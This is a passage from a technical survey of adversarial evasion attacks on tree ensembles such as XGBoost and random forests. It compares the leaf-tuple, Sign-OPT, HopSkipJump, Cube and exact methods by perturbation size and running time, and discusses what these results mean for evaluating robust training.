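The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues does not guarantee an exact answer. It describes an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, so each valid list corresponds to one box. The attack starts in a misclassified box. At each step, it replaces one tree's leaf with another from the same tree, choosing the replacement that gives the misclassified box closest to the original input. It stops when no replacement gives a closer misclassified box than the current one.

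The nearest point of a box is easy to compute. Each feature keeps its original value if the box allows it, and otherwise moves to the nearer end of the box's interval. In the toy ensemble, an attacker who starts at (1.9, 1.2) knows from the first box that the best point is the corner at (1, 1), whereas HopSkipJump jumped back and forth across that corner.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation in each iteration. The attack only has to change trees with a threshold at the current point, because no other tree prevents a feature from moving closer to its original value. For each of these trees, few alternative leaves overlap the small region where all the other trees' current leaves intersect. The attack updates the score by subtracting the old leaf value and adding the new one.

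On the MNIST model, which has 200 trees for each digit, the leaf-tuple attack considers only the 400 trees for the original and new labels. An average iteration examines about 368 neighbouring boxes, while sending one input through those 400 trees, each up to eight levels deep, takes up to 3,200 threshold tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore equate an iteration with roughly one model evaluation, compared with 200 for Sign-OPT, 100 to 632 for HopSkipJump and 100 for Cube. The leaf-tuple attack stops after about 159 iterations on average, so a complete descent from one starting point takes less computation than a single gradient estimate in Sign-OPT.

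That count leaves out some of the work. The published attack runs from 20 random starting points, and whenever it gets stuck, it makes up to 300 attempts to escape by randomly changing about a tenth of the features. On MNIST, these attempts reduced the average ℓ2 change from 0.108 to 0.072 but increased the time per input from 0.105 to 0.243 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a broader and a narrower search, both without the random escapes. The broader search tried every leaf of every tree and ran each resulting point through the whole ensemble. It reduced the average change from 0.108 to 0.081 but took more than 20 times as long. The narrower search moved only one feature at a time. It was slightly faster than the leaf-tuple attack but gave an average change of 0.229, because reaching another leaf often requires changing several features at once.

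An attack that changes one leaf at a time can still get stuck in a local minimum. On HIGGS, the attack's final box typically differed from the exact solution in 23 of 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changing up to eight leaves at once would let the attack reach the exact solution on about half of the inputs.

### Distance from the optimum

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on XGBoost models for nine datasets, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. They used 500 test inputs, or the whole test set where it was smaller. The table gives the exact average ℓ∞ change for eight of the datasets, followed by each attack's average as a multiple of it:

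| Dataset (features) | Exact minimum | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Leaf-tuple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8) | 0.056 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Breast cancer (10) | 0.222 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| ijcnn (22) | 0.031 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| HIGGS (28) | 0.004 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Covtype (54) | 0.028 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Webspam (254) | 0.0008 | 16.3 | 28.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
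| MNIST (784) | 0.014 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 0.013 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Label-only access is only a small disadvantage when the data has few features. On the breast cancer data, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump came within about 16% of the optimum. Cube did much worse there even though it uses the model's scores, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can be unreliable on some datasets.

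With hundreds of features, the label-only attacks made changes much larger than necessary. On MNIST, the smallest successful change averaged 0.014 per pixel, or about 4 of 255 grey levels, while Sign-OPT needed about 50. HopSkipJump on webspam had the largest multiple of the minimum change in the table. That multiple could be anywhere from 26 to 31, because the exact minimum is given to only one significant digit.

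The figures for HIGGS, covtype, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are also approximate because the exact method was too slow to run on all 500 inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 50 and compared its average on those with the other attacks' averages on all 500.

The gap is wider in other norms. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's average distance was 28 times the optimum in ℓ2 and 110 times in ℓ1, while the leaf-tuple attack stayed at about 1.7 times in both. Local minima are one cause, and another is probably that searching over directions leaves small, unnecessary changes in hundreds of pixels. Sign-OPT's average ℓ1 distance of 22.8 averages 0.029 across the 784 pixels, which hardly matters in ℓ∞ but adds up in ℓ1. A white-box attacker can see which changes cross no important threshold and undo them.

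Reading the trees does not guarantee a good attack, however. The comparison includes a white-box attack by Yang and colleagues that searches only boxes containing training examples. It came within 11% of the optimum on the breast cancer data, but its average change on MNIST was 0.983, almost the full range of a pixel and five times as large as Sign-OPT's. On MNIST, even the nearest misclassified box that contains a training example is usually far from the image being attacked.

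### Running times

Papers on black-box attacks usually count queries, but Zhang and colleagues measured time because queries are hard to count for a white-box attack, which inspects parts of trees without sending an input through the whole ensemble. They gave the black-box attacks XGBoost's fast C++ prediction code and let every attack use 20 threads. The average times per input for the ℓ∞ attacks were:

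| Dataset | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Leaf-tuple | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.31 s | 0.07 s | 0.23 s | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| Diabetes | 0.34 s | 0.07 s | 0.24 s | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| Webspam | 1.0 s | 0.45 s | 0.87 s | 0.051 s | 27.5 s |
| MNIST | 3.7 s | 28.7 s | 4.4 s | 0.24 s | 375 s |
| HIGGS | 0.47 s | 0.16 s | 0.86 s | 0.036 s | 52 min |

HopSkipJump's time on MNIST is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives 1.8 seconds, but its results table gives 28.7 seconds, with a note that the running time fluctuated. The lower figure is probably more typical, since HopSkipJump took 1.81 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, where the images and the ensemble have the same dimensions as for MNIST.

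On the four-tree breast cancer model, the exact method was faster than all three black-box attacks, so an owner of such a small ensemble has no reason to estimate its robustness with queries. On HIGGS, with 300 trees, the exact method would need 18 days for 500 inputs. The leaf-tuple attack would need 18 seconds, and its average matched the exact method's to three decimal places.

These times matter mainly to evaluators. The upper end of HopSkipJump's range, 632 queries, matches the number its usual schedule uses in the 40th iteration alone, so the whole run probably took about 17,000. An evaluator can run thousands of queries in a batch on a local model, but an outside attacker has to send them all to the service, which adds delay and may set off an alarm. An attacker who already has the trees sends no queries until the adversarial example is ready.

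### What weak attacks hide about robust training

An attack that overestimates the minimal perturbation can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on XGBoost models trained to withstand worst-case changes to the training inputs. The average ℓ∞ changes on MNIST were:

| Attack | Ordinary model | Robust model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
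| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

An evaluator with only Sign-OPT would conclude that robust training had made the model 2.6 times as robust, when the true factor is about 19. Most of the error comes from overestimating the ordinary model's robustness, because the change Sign-OPT finds is 13.9 times the optimum on that model and 1.9 times the optimum on the robust one.

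The distribution of MNIST pixel values may explain part of this. Most are close to 0 or 1, so a robust model can place its thresholds far from both. Every successful attack then has to make large changes, and a weak attack has fewer very close adversarial examples to miss.

The two columns use different samples. For the ordinary model, the exact figure covers 50 inputs and the others cover 500. For the robust model, the exact figure covers 500 or 1,000 inputs and the others cover 5,000. A second set of results uses the same sample sizes for both models, 50 inputs for the exact method and 500 for the others. Its exact average for the robust model is 0.278, which makes the improvement 20 times instead of 19, so the choice of sample makes little difference on MNIST.

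On ijcnn, using 500 inputs for both models reverses the conclusion. The exact average then rises from 0.031 for the ordinary model to 0.036 for the robust one. In the main results, it falls from 0.031 to 0.022, which makes robust training look harmful.

Evaluators can also measure how much robust training helps without using the slow exact method. For the average minimal perturbation on MNIST, a verification algorithm that reads the trees gave lower bounds of 0.011 for the ordinary model and 0.255 for the robust one. The leaf-tuple attack gave upper bounds of 0.029 and 0.298 on the same number of inputs. Robust training must therefore have increased the average by a factor of between 8.8 (0.255/0.029) and 27 (0.298/0.011). Verification and attack together took less than 10 seconds per input. With an upper bound from Sign-OPT for the ordinary model instead, the evaluator could prove an increase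 by a factor of only 1.3.

### When the measure is wrong

An evaluator with full access to the trees can still misjudge robustness by measuring the distance to adversarial examples that aren't the nearest ones. Cascioli and colleagues attacked ordinary random forests and forests trained with GROOT, a method that makes trees resist changes up to a chosen size. On MNIST, where they set that size to 0.3, GROOT raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.006 to 0.277, a factor of 46, as measured by the exact method. When they used Veritas, a fast white-box attack, the average distance rose only from 0.289 to 0.397.

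Veritas searches within a fixed distance for the example that the model misclassifies most confidently, not for the nearest one. The limit was 0.3 for the ordinary forest and 0.4 for the GROOT forest. Veritas's examples were almost at the limit in both cases, so their distances reflect the limit rather than the robustness of the forests.

The choice of norm can be just as misleading. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s by adding attacked images to the training data in every boosting round. The attack could change up to 28 pixels by any amount, so it limited ℓ0, the number of changed features. The hardened model resisted such changes better than any other model they tested, but it was easier to evade than the ordinary boosted model under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

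The hardened model was also too difficult for the exact method. The solver had not finished after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the best solutions it had found within an hour. These solutions give only upper bounds on the smallest change needed to evade the model. In ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the bounds are below the ordinary model's exact distances, so the hardened model is less robust in those norms. The claim that it is the most robust in ℓ0 is less certain, because a longer search might have found smaller changes.

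### Random forests

On random forests, Zhang and colleagues tested only Cube, the leaf-tuple attack and the exact method, with 100 inputs per dataset. The leaf-tuple attack's average ℓ2 perturbation matched the exact minimum to the reported precision on six of the nine datasets and was at most 7% above it on the other three. On boosted trees, its average for MNIST was 67% above the minimum.

Cube also came closer to the optimum. In ℓ∞, the norm it is designed for, its average perturbation on MNIST was 0.017, which is 1.9 times the exact minimum of 0.009, down from 4 times on the boosted model. On covtype, it was only 4% above the minimum. In ℓ2, which Cube doesn't try to minimise, its average on MNIST was still 3.2 times the optimum.

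The exact method was also much faster on forests than on boosted models. On HIGGS, it took 21 seconds per input for a forest of 300 trees, compared with 52 minutes for a boosted model with the same number of trees and maximum depth. But in the experiments of Cascioli and colleagues, forests usually took longer than boosted models, even though they had half as many trees, probably because the forests' trees could be up to ten levels deep instead of six.

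Zhang and colleagues' MNIST forest classified only 90.7% of test images correctly, so their results may not carry over to deeper, more accurate forests. The lack of label-only comparisons is a larger gap. Rossi's breast cancer test and the HopSkipJump experiment on thresholded digits both attacked forests using only labels, but neither included an exact minimum for comparison.

### Attacking many inputs

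White-box attackers with many inputs to alter can save further time because, as Cascioli and colleagues noticed, attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. On both MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples.

One method attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It looks for a small set of frequently changed features that suffices for most attacks, trying the top 5% first and expanding the set to at most 40%. A statistical test on batches of 100 inputs checks that restricting the search would miss fewer than a quarter of the adversarial examples that a full search can find. For each later input, the method fixes all the other features at their original values, cuts off every branch that the input can no longer reach, and runs the attack on the smaller trees.

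An adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also works on the full one, because both give the same output as long as the fixed features don't change. But a failed search on the pruned ensemble doesn't prove that the full one has no adversarial example. In the toy ensemble, fixing feature 2 at 0 would shrink tree B to a single leaf with value −1, and no change to feature 1 could then make the sum positive. Cascioli and colleagues therefore also tested a mixed version, which repeats the search on the full ensemble whenever the search on the pruned one fails.

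On average, pruning made attacks 9 times faster and found an adversarial example for 90% of the inputs on which the full search succeeded. The mixed version was 4 times faster and missed none. The gains varied widely, as these times for 10,000 inputs show:

| Attack and model | Dataset | Full search | Pruned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, XGBoost | MNIST | 23.9 min | 3.4 min | 4.7 min |
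| Exact, random forest | Vehicle | 3.8 h | 31.8 min | 39.3 min |
| Veritas, random forest | Road safety | 40.6 min | 1.2 min | 13.0 min |
| Veritas, GROOT forest | Fashion-MNIST | 32.2 min | 0.9 min | 1.6 min |

Pruning and the mixed version are faster than the full search but find larger perturbations. With the exact method on the XGBoost model for MNIST, the average distance rose from 0.006 to 0.021 with pruning and 0.020 with the mixed version, because the nearest adversarial example often requires changing a feature outside the chosen set. The larger distances are acceptable for producing training examples or for checking whether any example exists within a set distance, where the mixed version gives the same answer as the full search. Finding the minimal perturbation still requires the full search. The method brought no consistent benefit on datasets with fewer than 25 features.

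Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf-tuple attack on four XGBoost models. For 10,000 MNIST inputs, Veritas took 0.8 minutes and the leaf-tuple attack took 48. But the two attacks solve different problems, since Veritas can stop at any adversarial example within the allowed distance, while the leaf-tuple attack keeps moving closer to the original input.

A black-box attacker could also try limiting later searches to features that mattered in earlier ones. Cascioli and colleagues tested only white-box attacks, so it is unknown how many fewer queries a black-box attacker would need. A label-only attacker would first have to find out which changes mattered, because a search over directions alters almost every feature. Resetting the features one at a time and checking the label would take up to 784 queries for an MNIST image.

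### Comparisons with equal query budgets

The black-box attacks in the 2020 comparison had different numbers of starting points and stopped after different amounts of work, so the results don't show how far each one gets with a given number of queries. Part of the gap to the optimum comes from missing information and part from these settings, but the comparison doesn't show how much comes from each. BOSH, for example, improved on OPT while still using only labels.

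More recent work hasn't filled this gap. Rajhans and Khawarev didn't match the budgets of their three attacks either, but HopSkipJump and Square Attack happened to use similar numbers of queries, so Square Attack's clear lead on several models is fairly good evidence that scores help when queries are scarce, though it doesn't show how close either attack came to the minimum.

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to give several black-box attacks the same number of queries on tree ensembles and measure the results against the exact minimum. Computing time is hardly an obstacle to such a comparison for models of moderate size. Cascioli and colleagues found the exact answer for the 50-tree XGBoost model for MNIST in an average of about 0.14 seconds per input.
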